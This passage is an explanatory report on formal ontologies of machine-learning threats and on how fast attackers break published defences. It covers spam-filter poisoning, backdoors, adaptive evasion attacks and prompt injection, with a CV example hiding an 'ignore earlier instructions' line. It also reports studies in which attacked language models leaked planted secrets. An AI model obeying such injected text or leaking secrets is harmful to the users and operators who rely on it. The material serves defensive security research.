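# Ontologies of threats to machine-learning systems, and whether they can keep pace with attackers

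## Threat models, ontologies and what keeping pace means

An ontology of machine-learning threats is a formal, machine-readable account of attacks on systems that learn from data, the defences against those attacks, the parts of a system that each attack affects, and the relations between them. It is formal so that software can draw conclusions from it. If a firm describes its spam filter or chatbot in the same vocabulary, a program can work out which of the recorded attacks apply to it. Researchers, standards bodies and security organisations have all built such ontologies or something close to them. Whether an ontology stays useful depends largely on how quickly people update it, because attackers invent new methods, researchers break defences that had looked sound, and the software cannot use any of this until someone records it.

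### A threat model for an office spam filter

Security engineers start from a threat model, a statement of what needs protecting, from whom, and what the attacker knows and can do. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a set of principles by fifteen practitioners, reduces the exercise to four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough.

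An office spam filter might retrain every week on the messages that staff mark as spam. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), a specification from a European standards body, lists the people to consider in any such system: the owners of the data, the suppliers of the system and its model, the suppliers of training data, the users, and outsiders who can influence an input. ETSI uses a face-recognition login as its example and notes that one person may hold several of these roles. This overlap causes trouble in the spam filter, because the staff both use and train it. Strangers also train it, because any message they send may end up among the marked mail.

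*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be to get messages past the filter while it otherwise works normally (violating integrity), to make the filter so unreliable that the office switches it off (violating availability), or to learn private information about the system, its users or its data.

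Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the features that the filter looks at, f the learning algorithm, and w the parameters that training produced. An attacker with perfect knowledge has all four, which is rarely realistic but gives the worst case. A more typical attacker knows X and f, gathers similar data D̂ from elsewhere, trains a stand-in model on it to estimate the parameters, and tries out attacks on that model. Biggio and Roli point out that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows something about the target, such as that a spam filter learned from e-mail.

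An attacker's capability is what they can change. Some attackers can alter only the messages they send to a trained spam filter, while others can also get messages into its training data. Both are constrained because their spam must stay readable to sell anything.

One threat model for the office might then specify protecting the delivery of genuine mail against an outsider who knows the learning algorithm, has never seen the office's mail, and can send any number of messages that staff will mark as spam. Answering the Manifesto's last two questions requires a statement like this, because a defence that stops this outsider may not stop an employee with access to the stored mail.

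### Doing, learning and revealing the wrong thing

ETSI sorts attacks on models by what the attacker wants to force the model to do, learn or reveal.

Making a model *do* the wrong thing is evasion: the attacker changes an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. A malware author, for instance, alters a program until a security product classes it as harmless. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, state the classic version as an optimisation problem. Given an input x and a classifier C, find the smallest change δ that flips the answer:

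minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ C(x), with x + δ still a valid input.

‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change. For images, a small δ means a person sees no difference. Biggio and Roli reasonably object to building security tests around this formula. A spammer wants the filter to be confidently wrong and doesn't care about making the smallest possible change. He will use any changes that leave the message readable, such as misspelling words that count against it and adding words common in legitimate mail.

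Poisoning makes a model *learn* the wrong thing by tampering with its training data or with the model itself. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes two poisoning attacks on SpamBayes, an open spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam full of ordinary words. The victim correctly marks these messages as spam, so the filter learns to treat ordinary words as a sign of spam and blocks genuine mail. Because the labels are correct, telling staff to mark their mail more carefully would not help. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter unusable. The second attack targeted a single message that the victim was expected to receive, and a well-informed attacker could keep it out of the inbox 90% of the time.

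A backdoor is a subtler form of poisoning. The attacker adds a small pattern, such as a patch in the corner of an image, to some training examples and labels them all as one class. The trained model behaves normally unless an input contains the pattern. Backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

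Attacks that extract information target either the training data or the model itself. An attacker may reconstruct training examples, find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or copy the model by querying it. The copy may be valuable in itself, but ETSI also treats model theft as preparation for evasion attacks, because an attacker can practise them privately on a good copy.

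Prompt injection, a term from 2022, came later than these three aims and does not fit neatly among them. The attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its user's or operator's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter's system that asks a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next.

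The title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can properly prevent SQL injection by using queries in which the database engine never treats the input as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix. If the model can also send mail or call other software, he advises designers to assume that an attacker will do the worst that direct access to those tools would allow.

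### One poisoning attack, written three ways

Suppose a security team wants to record the dictionary attack. The simplest record is an entry in a list, with a name, a date and a one-sentence description. That works well enough for a human reader, but a program can do little with the entry except find it by searching for its words.

A taxonomy is a classification in which the only relation is "is a kind of". In ETSI's scheme, data poisoning is a kind of information corruption, which is a kind of manipulation, which is a kind of threat. If the dictionary attack is filed under data poisoning, a program that searches for every form of manipulation will return it. The NIST taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues gives each kind of attack a number, but its index shows that some attacks don't fit in a single branch. Prompt injection appears under four headings, because an attacker can use it against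 availability, integrity or privacy, or to misuse the model. Model poisoning has three numbers, depending on the branch.

A tree cannot show that the dictionary attack works through the training mail, that a particular defence addresses it, or that one attack enables another. In ETSI's example, an impostor often has to intercept some data before he can impersonate someone.

An ontology is a formal description of the classes of things in a domain and the typed relations between them. "Is a kind of" becomes one relation among many. In an ontology the attack might look like this:

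- DictionaryAttack *is a kind of* DataPoisoning
- DictionaryAttack *modifies* TrainingMail
- DictionaryAttack *degrades* MailDelivery
- RONI *counters* DictionaryAttack

RONI, also from Nelson's group, is a cleaning method that leaves out any training message that lowers the filter's accuracy. These relations also let a program start from TrainingMail and look up which attacks modify it, or what counters those attacks.

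Fixed definitions matter here as much as the relations do. Biggio and Roli call an attack "targeted" when it aims at particular samples or users, but they note that another group uses the word for an attack that forces one particular wrong answer. A program that merged the two groups' findings by keyword would mix up different attacks. Biggio and Roli also complain that researchers on deep networks, who took up the subject around 2014, rediscovered attacks that people working on spam and malware had already described. A shared record with agreed terms might have saved some of that work, but only if the newcomers had consulted it.

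### Triples, classes and reasoners

Each of the four lines above is a triple of subject, predicate and object. ETSI's basic example is "ThreatAgent enacts Threat", which can be reversed to "Threat is enacted by ThreatAgent". Subjects and objects may be classes, such as "spam filter that learns from marked mail", or instances of a class, such as the copy of SpamBayes on the office's server.

People usually write ontologies using two standards from the World Wide Web Consortium. RDF, the Resource Description Framework, supplies the triples. OWL, the Web Ontology Language, adds ways to define classes more exactly, for example by stating that two classes share no members, or that every member of a class has a given relation to something else. A collection of such facts about attacks, defences and systems is a knowledge base, although many knowledge bases lack a formal ontology.

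The return on this effort is the reasoner, a program that derives the statements that follow logically from an ontology and its facts. Suppose that the office's knowledge base holds four triples:

1. OfficeMail *uses* FilterA
2. FilterA *is an instance of* SpamBayesFilter
3. SpamBayesFilter *is a subclass of* MailTrainedFilter
4. MailTrainedFilter *is vulnerable to* DictionaryAttack

The fourth is shorthand for a claim about every member of the class. The ontology also contains a rule that anything using a component vulnerable to an attack is exposed to that attack. The reasoner derives from lines 2 and 3 that FilterA is a MailTrainedFilter. Line 4 then implies that FilterA is vulnerable to the dictionary attack, and line 1 and the rule together imply a new triple that nobody entered, "OfficeMail *is exposed to* DictionaryAttack". If the office later buys another filter of the same class,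 the same conclusion follows for that filter as soon as somebody records the purchase.

The logic is sound, but the conclusion may be wrong because line 4 is a bold claim. Nelson and his co-authors tested SpamBayes and thought that other filters with the same learning algorithm might also be vulnerable. They added that some, such as SpamAssassin, use the learner as only one part of a broader strategy. An editor who carelessly files SpamAssassin under MailTrainedFilter will get an unqualified warning about an attack that the experiment didn't test on it. It is safer to read "is exposed to" as meaning that somebody should check whether the attack works.

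An ontology must also limit what it expresses if a reasoner is to finish its work. *Structuring Security* (Lourenço, Adão and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ontologies in computer security, describes three grades of OWL. OWL Lite handles simple hierarchies, OWL DL allows richer definitions while keeping the reasoning complete, and OWL Full allows almost anything but does not guarantee that a reasoner can settle every question.

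### When nothing is on record

OWL follows the open-world assumption, which treats a statement missing from the knowledge base as unknown rather than false. By contrast, passengers who see no 9:40 train on a railway timetable rightly conclude that none leaves at that time.

Suppose the office replaces FilterA with FilterB, a new product for which the knowledge base records no attacks. The reasoner does not derive that FilterB is exposed to any attack. It does not derive that FilterB is safe either, since "FilterB is not exposed to DictionaryAttack" would have to be stated or follow from other statements. This is the right behaviour for security, because an empty record may mean that FilterB is robust, that nobody has attacked it yet, or that somebody has and the editors missed the paper.

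However, a tool that prints "0 threats found" invites people to assume that there are no threats, whatever logic the tool uses. ETSI describes a similar mistake with antivirus software that learns from examples. The software recognises only the malware families in its training set, but users who do not realise this assume that it will catch new ones too.

The assumption is also inconvenient. An engineer may want to know which of the firm's systems lack a defence against poisoning. The reasoner cannot infer that a system lacks one, because a defence might exist that nobody recorded. In practice the engineer runs an ordinary database query, which treats unrecorded defences as absent. This is harmless for the firm's own defences, because the worst outcome is an unnecessary check. But treating unrecorded attacks as absent can lead the firm to believe wrongly that it is safe.

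ETSI considers most ontologies incomplete, partly because each covers one domain while real things belong to several. It gives the example of an ontology of the nightshade family, which relates the potato to the tomato but not to dishes such as poutine. A language model that reads CVs similarly belongs to machine learning, web security and personnel management, and the danger may come from any of them.

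### Why attack and defence form a race

Biggio and Roli use the history of spam to show how security problems develop. Filters learned to recognise words typical of spam, so spammers misspelled those words and added innocent ones. In 2005 they began putting the message inside an image, which text filters could not read. By 2006 and 2007 image spam was arriving in bulk, and defenders responded with fingerprints of known images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then covered the images with random noise, much like the distortion in a CAPTCHA, and defenders trained classifiers on the images' visual features. Image spam declined after that, and spammers moved on to other tricks.

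This is the reactive form of the race, in which each side studies the other's last move. A reactive defender cannot prevent an attack that nobody has seen before, so Biggio and Roli recommend a proactive cycle. Before deployment, the designer identifies plausible threats, simulates them against the system, adds defences where they seem necessary, and repeats the process.

Their case for anticipation is persuasive, but they acknowledge that the designer can simulate only the attackers he imagines, and real ones may want something else. They also grant that reacting can be more convenient and effective in some applications, and recommend frequent retraining on newly collected attacks. Attackers can exploit retraining too. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors in industrial plants that retrain on data from normal operation, so an attacker can feed them corrupted readings until a real attack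 looks ordinary. The office filter, which retrains weekly, has the same weakness.

A knowledge base of threats is partly proactive and partly reactive. A designer who consults it before deployment is acting proactively, but its contents are mostly reactive because an attack is usually added after somebody has published or suffered it. The reasoner extends the contents slightly by inferring that a known attack also threatens a new system of a known class. It will not come up with a new kind of attack, as image spam was in 2004.

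The volume of material makes this harder. Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,354 papers on the subject posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024, or about 260 a month. Many report defences, few of which are final. Widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that support much of modern cryptography, so people adopt defences because they appear to work. Vassilev and colleagues warn that new techniques may defeat many of them. Editors of a knowledge base therefore have to correct old entries as well as add new ones.

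### Four delays

From here on, this report uses four delays to assess every ontology, catalogue and tool. The terms were devised for this comparison and are not established in the field.

| Delay | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recording delay | somebody publishes an attack or first uses it | the knowledge base has an entry for it |
| Schema delay | a new kind of threat appears | the knowledge base has the classes and relations needed to describe it |
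| Revision delay | somebody breaks a defence | the knowledge base has a corrected account of that defence |
| Assessment delay | a new entry appears | the owners of the deployed systems it concerns have reassessed them |

A short recording delay can hide a long schema delay. If an ontology's only classes for data are "training data" and "test input", its editors could enter the CV attack within a day by filing it as a kind of evasion. But the entry would be misleading, because the ontology would have no place to record that the text acts as an instruction, or that the damage depends on which tools the model can use. Software using that entry might recommend defences designed for altered images.

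Revision delay does harm by leaving outdated advice in place. As long as an ontology contains the triple "RONI counters DictionaryAttack", a tool will keep recommending RONI, even after somebody has found a way around it. Whether OWL can record such a reversal gracefully is a separate problem, which arose during the development of one research ontology.

A reasoner directly shortens only the assessment delay. It can flag a new attack soon after the entry appears if the description of the office's mail system is up to date, but if the description still names last year's filter, the warning will be about the wrong product. Somebody still has to test the filter and decide what to do. The other three delays depend mainly on how quickly people, or the language models that some groups now use, read the literature and change the knowledge base.

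How quickly an ontology needs to add an entry depends on the attack. Spammers invented image spam in 2005 and sent it in bulk over the next two years, so an entry two years late would have arrived after much of the spam had been sent. If David C is right that no complete fix for prompt injection is coming, an entry on it that arrives two years late still describes a current threat, but the delay harms systems designed in the meantime.

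## Published defences and the attacks that broke them

How often a knowledge base needs correcting depends on how often researchers break defences, and how soon after publication. Both are fairly well documented for evasion and prompt injection. Four times since 2017, a small team including the security researcher Nicholas Carlini has collected a batch of recent defences and attacked them all. The teams used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence they must defeat. Designers often test a new defence only against existing attacks, which are much easier to withstand.

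### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Evasion attacks on image classifiers produce adversarial examples, images altered too slightly for a person to notice. By 2017 attempts to make classifiers label such images correctly had mostly failed, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten of these detectors from seven papers. They considered three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one who knew its design but had no copy of it, and one who had full access.

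Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the attacker who was unaware of them. Against the attacker with full knowledge of the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. Once Carlini and Wagner took it into account, their attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. An attacker without a copy of the detector still succeeded 98% of the time. The best of the ten detectors ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off. On small colour photographs, it forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger, but these were still too small for a person to notice.

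Six of the seven papers on these detectors have preprint dates between December 2016 and April 2017, and Carlini and Wagner posted their attacks in May 2017. Nine of the ten detectors therefore lasted five months or less, and two of them about one month. The attacks might have come sooner, but seven of the detectors had no released code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them first.

The next batch of defences came from a single conference, ICLR 2018. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine of the conference's papers that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the classifier and the defence. Seven of the nine defences relied on denying the attacker a usable gradient, the signal that shows which changes to an image will push the classifier towards a mistake. Athalye and his colleagues completely bypassed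 six of the seven. One, which transformed images before classifying them, had kept over 60% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack but fell to 0% under the new one. Another fell from 46% to 9%. The seventh, Defense-GAN, still classified 55% of the attacked images correctly.

Athalye and his co-authors posted this paper in February 2018, before ICLR had met. They presented it at a conference three months after ICLR, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. An editor who waited for the published proceedings would have entered seven defences as sound when they had already been broken.

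By 2020 many designers were following guidelines on how to test defences, such as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences that their own designers tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. Designers had also become more open with their code, and Tramèr's team could get it for every defence they studied.

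Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, again assuming an attacker with full access, and broke all of them. One classifier's accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 50% to 0.16%, another's from 57% to under 5%, and a third's from 48.4% to zero. A detector with a claimed detection rate of 71.4% detected none of the attacks. In the mildest case, accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, roughly the same network's accuracy without the defence. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply.

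The designers had typically reused an adaptive attack that beat an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. The thirteen papers date from 2018 to 2020, and the oldest defence had gone unbroken for more than a year when Tramèr's team posted its attacks in February 2020.

Not every attacker has full access. The outsider in the office spam filter's threat model has never seen the stored mail and has no copy of the trained filter. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defences against adaptive attackers who lack full access, because a defence that fails against an insider might still hold off a weaker opponent. The 98% figure from 2017 shows that this cannot be taken for granted. Still, a knowledge base that marks a defence only as "broken" omits what the successful attacker knew, which its users need to know.

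### Language models, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did the same for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested twelve defences. Some address prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its makers' rules. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and their access ranged from the model's internal workings to only its replies. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

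The following seven have dates precise enough to measure how long each had been public:

| Defence | What it does | Published | Success of adaptive attack | Months to October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StruQ | trains the model on example attacks | February 2024 | every case tested | 20 |
| Spotlighting | marks which text to trust | March 2024 | above 95% | 19 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | October 2024 | above 95% | 12 |
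| PromptGuard | filters text with a separate classifier | May 2025 | above 90% | 5 |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | May 2025 | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task | 5 |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on example attacks | July 2025 | 96% | 3 |
| PIGuard | filters text with a separate classifier | July 2025 | 71% | 3 |

Attack success rates were far lower in fixed tests. As few as 1% of a standard set of ready-made attacks got past Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate.

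Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with over 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes, and the entrants beat all 40 challenges. The team compared people with its automated search on a subset, where the search succeeded in 69% of cases and the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

The twelve results cannot be used to rank the defences, because each was tested roughly as its designers had chosen. Nor do they show what resources an attack would need, which the team deliberately left aside. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are still worth having against unsophisticated attackers. The last column of the table gives upper limits, since someone else may have broken a defence earlier. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recounts that Zhan and colleagues had already beaten eight published prompt-injection defences in a March 2025 paper, with success rates above 50%.

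The 2026 results are more varied. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attempts on nine defensive set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With default safety settings on, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret that the testers planted, the first two within ten rounds. Only one set-up leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, and it used ordinary program code to check each reply before the user saw it. That result is impressive, but the task was narrow. Judging whether the user wanted the e-mail that a model is about to send would be much harder for a program than searching a reply for a known secret.

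In June, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured how much more often adaptive attacks succeed than fixed ones. On one small model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, while the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The adaptive attackers could only observe what the defended system did and try again.

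Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the most robust model and the strongest attacker in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). When the attacker could query it only 150 times, 13% of attacks succeeded, compared with 34% at the largest query budget tested. Both figures come from the same experiment, so the increase can be attributed to the attacker having more tries. The 34% is also well below the previous year's 90%, but the tests differ too much to say how much of that difference is progress.

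Attackers are also getting more help from software. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues insisted that adaptive attacks could not be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that claim by having language models try to break image defences unaided. The agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Those figures come from early 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. All three 2026 prompt-injection studies above used automated attackers. Prompt injection is probably easier to automate than attacks on image defences, since the attacker only has to write text and check the result. If the trend continues, attackers will break defences sooner after publication, and editors will have more corrections to make.

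### Adversarial training and certified defences

The four Carlini studies together cover 44 defences, and the attackers defeated 42 fully or partly. The teams do not seem to have picked easy targets. Carlini and Wagner used the first seven papers on detection, Athalye's team took every paper at one conference that met its criteria, and Tramèr's team reported on all the defences it initially selected.

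Both survivors, from the 2018 batch, use adversarial training. The designer attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answer for each attacked image. Mathematically, ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average error L small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image x with label y:

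minimise over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

The limit ε sets how much the attacker may change each pixel value. With a limit of about 3% of the value's range, the better of the two surviving defences kept 47% accuracy on small colour photographs, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its designers' claims. An undefended network classifies 95% of such photographs correctly when nobody attacks it, so 47% is hardly security in the everyday sense.

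Adversarial training runs an attack at every training step to carry out the inner maximisation, and a seven-step attack makes training take roughly eight times the computation. Athalye and colleagues add that the method had proved difficult on large image collections, and that training against one measure of change gives only limited protection against others. Combining it with a second defence can make matters worse. One such combination in the 2018 study was reported to have 80% accuracy but had only 30% under attack, well below adversarial training alone. The classifier whose accuracy fell to 0.16% in 2020 also combined adversarial training with a second defence.

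Seven years after that first test, Nasr and colleagues still singled out adversarial training as the approach with meaningful robustness, but only when the designer searches for new attacks throughout training, and only against the kind of attack searched for. They broke StruQ, MetaSecAlign and a third defence, all of which had trained on attacks prepared by weaker methods. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* also describes adversarial training as brittle if the training examples miss some of the strategies attackers use.

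Certified defences offer more. For a particular input x, a certificate is a proof that

C(x + δ) = C(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

so no change below the stated size alters the classifier C's answer. If the proof is right and the software matches it, this covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Athalye and colleagues left two defences with provable claims out of their study. For a knowledge base, a certificate is the ideal entry, because a later attack cannot overturn it as long as the entry gives ε and the way of measuring change.

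However, the guarantee doesn't cover a change slightly above the limit or one of a different sort, and a certificate for a trained network doesn't show whether somebody poisoned the training data. The network's original answer may also be wrong. Proofs tend to become harder as networks grow, and certified networks are usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. Biggio and Roli's objection to small changes applies here as well, since a spammer can add as many innocent words as he likes.

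*Position* (2025), which argues that research on attacks against language models is making no progress at all, says that progress has been slow even on this restricted problem. It calls robustness to small changes a "toy" problem and considers the newer problems less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Certificates do not carry over easily to prompt injection, for example. A job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV has no reason to keep it short, so there is no obvious limit ε on the size of the change for a certificate to cover.

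A defence may also be "provable" in some other sense. MELON, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, is described as provable in its paper's title. It runs the model a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the model tries to take the same actions. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers did not know how MELON worked, and 95% when they did. An editor entering such a defence would have to record what its designers had proved and under which assumptions, because the word "provable" does not specify either.

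For language models, the more promising defences may be those that rely on something the attacker can't control. *Beyond Pattern Matching* gives the example of a text's origin, and the program that checked replies in the April 2026 study also fits. So far, test results support these defences, but they have no certificate of the kind that exists for images.

### Twelve papers a working day

Vassilev and colleagues counted about 260 papers a month up to July 2024, or roughly twelve per working day. If the rate has held steady since then, the total since 2021 passed 18,000 before October 2026. StruQ was public for 20 months before Nasr and colleagues broke it, and at the same rate researchers would have posted about 5,200 papers in that time.

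The count does not separate defences from attacks, surveys and other papers. If one paper in twenty proposes a defence, which is a cautious estimate, 13 new defences appear each month. At that rate, the 44 defences in the four studies, spread over more than eight years, would amount to less than four months' output. Other researchers break defences too, but most published defences have probably never faced an outside team determined to defeat them.

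### Whether the record is worth keeping

This leads sceptics to doubt that a knowledge base of defences is very informative. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. According to Nasr and colleagues, a test can at most fail to prove that a defence is broken, and defences with near-perfect scores on public tests are often among the easiest to break. Even the designers' own adaptive tests were weak evidence in 2020. On this view, a triple such as "StruQ *counters* PromptInjection" records mainly that StruQ's designers did not manage to break their own defence.

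The sceptics are largely right about successes, but their argument does not apply to failures. A working attack shows that a defence is flawed, whatever is published later, and knowing about it can keep the next designer from repeating the mistake. The rise in adaptive testing between 2017 and 2020 suggests that designers learn from such failures.

Researchers also forget earlier failures or never hear of them, even though the papers describing them were free to read throughout. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) showed that combining several weak defences does not produce a strong one. Three years later, Tramèr's team broke three more defences built from combinations of models, all published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers overlooked the field's earlier lessons when they moved on to language models, and that testing there had become worse than it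 was for image classifiers a decade earlier.

A structured record might have helped with this kind of forgetting. A designer building a prompt filter in 2024 had little reason to look up 2017 detectors of altered handwriting. Yet both defences use one neural network to protect another, and both failed because an attacker could fool both networks at once. An ontology with a class for that design would show new designers the earlier failures. The KU Leuven ontology is an attempt at such a record, listing which attack broke which defence.

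To be useful, each entry would need to record what the attacker knew, how many tries they had, and whether anyone besides the designers had seriously attacked the defence. Users of MITRE ATLAS, a continually updated catalogue of attacks on AI, could reasonably ask for the same information about the mitigations it lists.

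## The KU Leuven ontology, which records which attack broke which defence

Davy Preuveneers and Wouter Joosen, of KU Leuven in Belgium, tried to record this race between attackers and designers in an ontology, which they built within KINAITICS, an EU-funded research project. CORDIS's page of the project's results, *Cyber-kinetic attacks using Artificial Intelligence*, lists their paper, *An Ontology-Based Cybersecurity Framework for AI-Enabled Systems and Applications* (2024). They wanted a firm to be able to describe an application once and have a reasoner work out whether it relies on a defence that somebody has since broken.

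The KU Leuven ontology builds on two catalogues by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. ATT&CK describes what intruders do in ordinary computer networks, and ATLAS extends the same scheme to machine learning. Both describe attacks at three levels of detail. A tactic is what an attacker wants to achieve at some stage of the attack, a technique is a way of achieving it, and a procedure is what a particular attacker did, step by step.

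### What ATLAS lacked in January 2024

Preuveneers and Joosen found ATLAS too general for automated reasoning. For instance, its "Reconnaissance" tactic included the technique of searching for the victim's published research, with a sub-technique of searching journals and conference proceedings. An analyst may find this a useful reminder, but a reasoner can't use it to determine whether a particular image classifier is vulnerable.

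The version they used, 4.5.1, had 14 tactics, 46 techniques, 36 sub-techniques, 20 mitigations and 22 case studies. Most of the detail was in the case studies. One covers the evasion of a neural network that detects malware's network traffic. It labels the steps with tactics and techniques, but explains what happened in prose meant for analysts. It also cites research in plain text rather than by DOI, a paper's unique identifier, so a program may fail to match two references to the same work.

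The mitigations were just as general. "Input Restoration" recommended processing an image to undo any tampering, but gave no method. ATLAS linked "Model Hardening" to the techniques "Evade ML Model" and "Erode ML Model Integrity", but did not record which mitigations attackers had since overcome.

To fix this, MITRE would first need to add entries for individual defences to its catalogue. Marking a whole mitigation as broken would be too coarse, because one mitigation can cover defences with different results. Model hardening, for example, includes both adversarial training, which partly survived the tests described above, and many defences that failed them.

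### From a threat-exchange format to OWL

MITRE publishes ATT&CK in STIX 2.1 (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format for exchanging information about threats. Preuveneers and Joosen used version 14.1, from November 2023. A few lines of Python can search a STIX file, but a reasoner cannot derive anything new from it. As Lourenço and colleagues explain, RDF and OWL encode what the entries mean as well as how they are laid out. This makes inference possible.

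A committee at OASIS, a standards body, had already done part of the conversion by writing an OWL version of STIX. However, STIX does not translate neatly into OWL because it stores every relationship as a separate object. To record that measure M mitigates technique T, STIX needs one object for M, one for T and one for the relationship, whereas a triple links M to T directly. The extra object makes the data harder to query, but it can hold a date or a condition, which a bare triple cannot.

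Preuveneers and Joosen added 14 classes, 4 kinds of relation between objects, and 22 kinds of attribute for ATT&CK, then wrote a program to convert the whole catalogue. ATLAS came in a different file format, but another project had already translated it into STIX and combined it with the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks. Preuveneers and Joosen used this combined version, which suits attacks that begin with an ordinary intrusion. For example, an attacker might use an ATT&CK technique, such as intercepting a login code, to reach a firm's training data and then poison it.

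Since a program does the conversion, an editor could rerun it whenever MITRE publishes a new release. If the file format stayed the same, this would add new techniques with little work, but it would not add links between individual attacks and defences, because MITRE's files did not contain them in 2024.

### Describing a paper so that software can use it

Preuveneers and Joosen added those links themselves, at the level of procedures. They described about 60 research papers on attacks and defences. Each description records which defences an attack has broken, or which attacks a defence has overcome. It also covers the machine-learning pipeline with its inputs and outputs, the datasets used in the experiments, the attacker's access to the model, the publication details, and the ATLAS technique or mitigation the work belongs to.

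Sixty papers are about 0.5 per cent of the 11,354 that Vassilev and colleagues counted up to July 2024. Preuveneers and Joosen called the collection a work in progress, but considered it large enough to show that the approach was feasible and to measure how much computation the reasoning took.

They described the publications with the SPAR (Semantic Publishing and Referencing) vocabularies, which give each paper and author a single identifier. One of these, the Citation Typing Ontology (CiTO), adds the reason for a citation, which an ordinary reference list omits. An editor can state that one paper *extends*, *updates*, *supports* or *disputes* another, or that it *uses data from* or *uses a method in* the other. For example, the designers of GramBeddings, a system for recognising malicious web addresses, cite the earlier system URLNet because they compare the two. Software can combine these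 typed citations with publication dates to reconstruct the order in which people proposed, broke and replaced defences.

Users query the reasoner in Manchester syntax, a notation for OWL that uses words such as "and", "some" and "not" instead of logical symbols. They can ask which defences attackers have broken, which attacks apply to malware detectors, or which attacks work without access to the model's internals. For people who would rather not write queries, Preuveneers and Joosen built a prototype web service that runs prepared queries about a particular application. Other security tools can also call the service.

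### An averaging filter, before and after the attack

One of their examples is a very simple defence against altered images. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, mainly proposed a way to detect adversarial examples. They also reported that a small blur could restore many of the images that they had detected. The blur replaces each pixel with the average of the 3×3 square around it:

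new value = (sum of the nine pixel values in the square) / 9.

It works against the fast gradient sign attack, which moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount ε. Within a 3×3 square, some pixels go up and others down, so the changes largely cancel. If five rise and four fall, the average moves by only ε/9.

Preuveneers and Joosen use the filter to fill in what ATLAS left open under "Input Restoration". With names simplified for illustration, the entry might contain these triples:

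- AverageFilter *is an instance of* Defence
- AverageFilter *implements* InputRestoration
- AverageFilter *mitigates* FastGradientSign

Suppose that a firm also has an application called PhotoSorter, and that its engineers have entered "PhotoSorter *reliesOn* AverageFilter".

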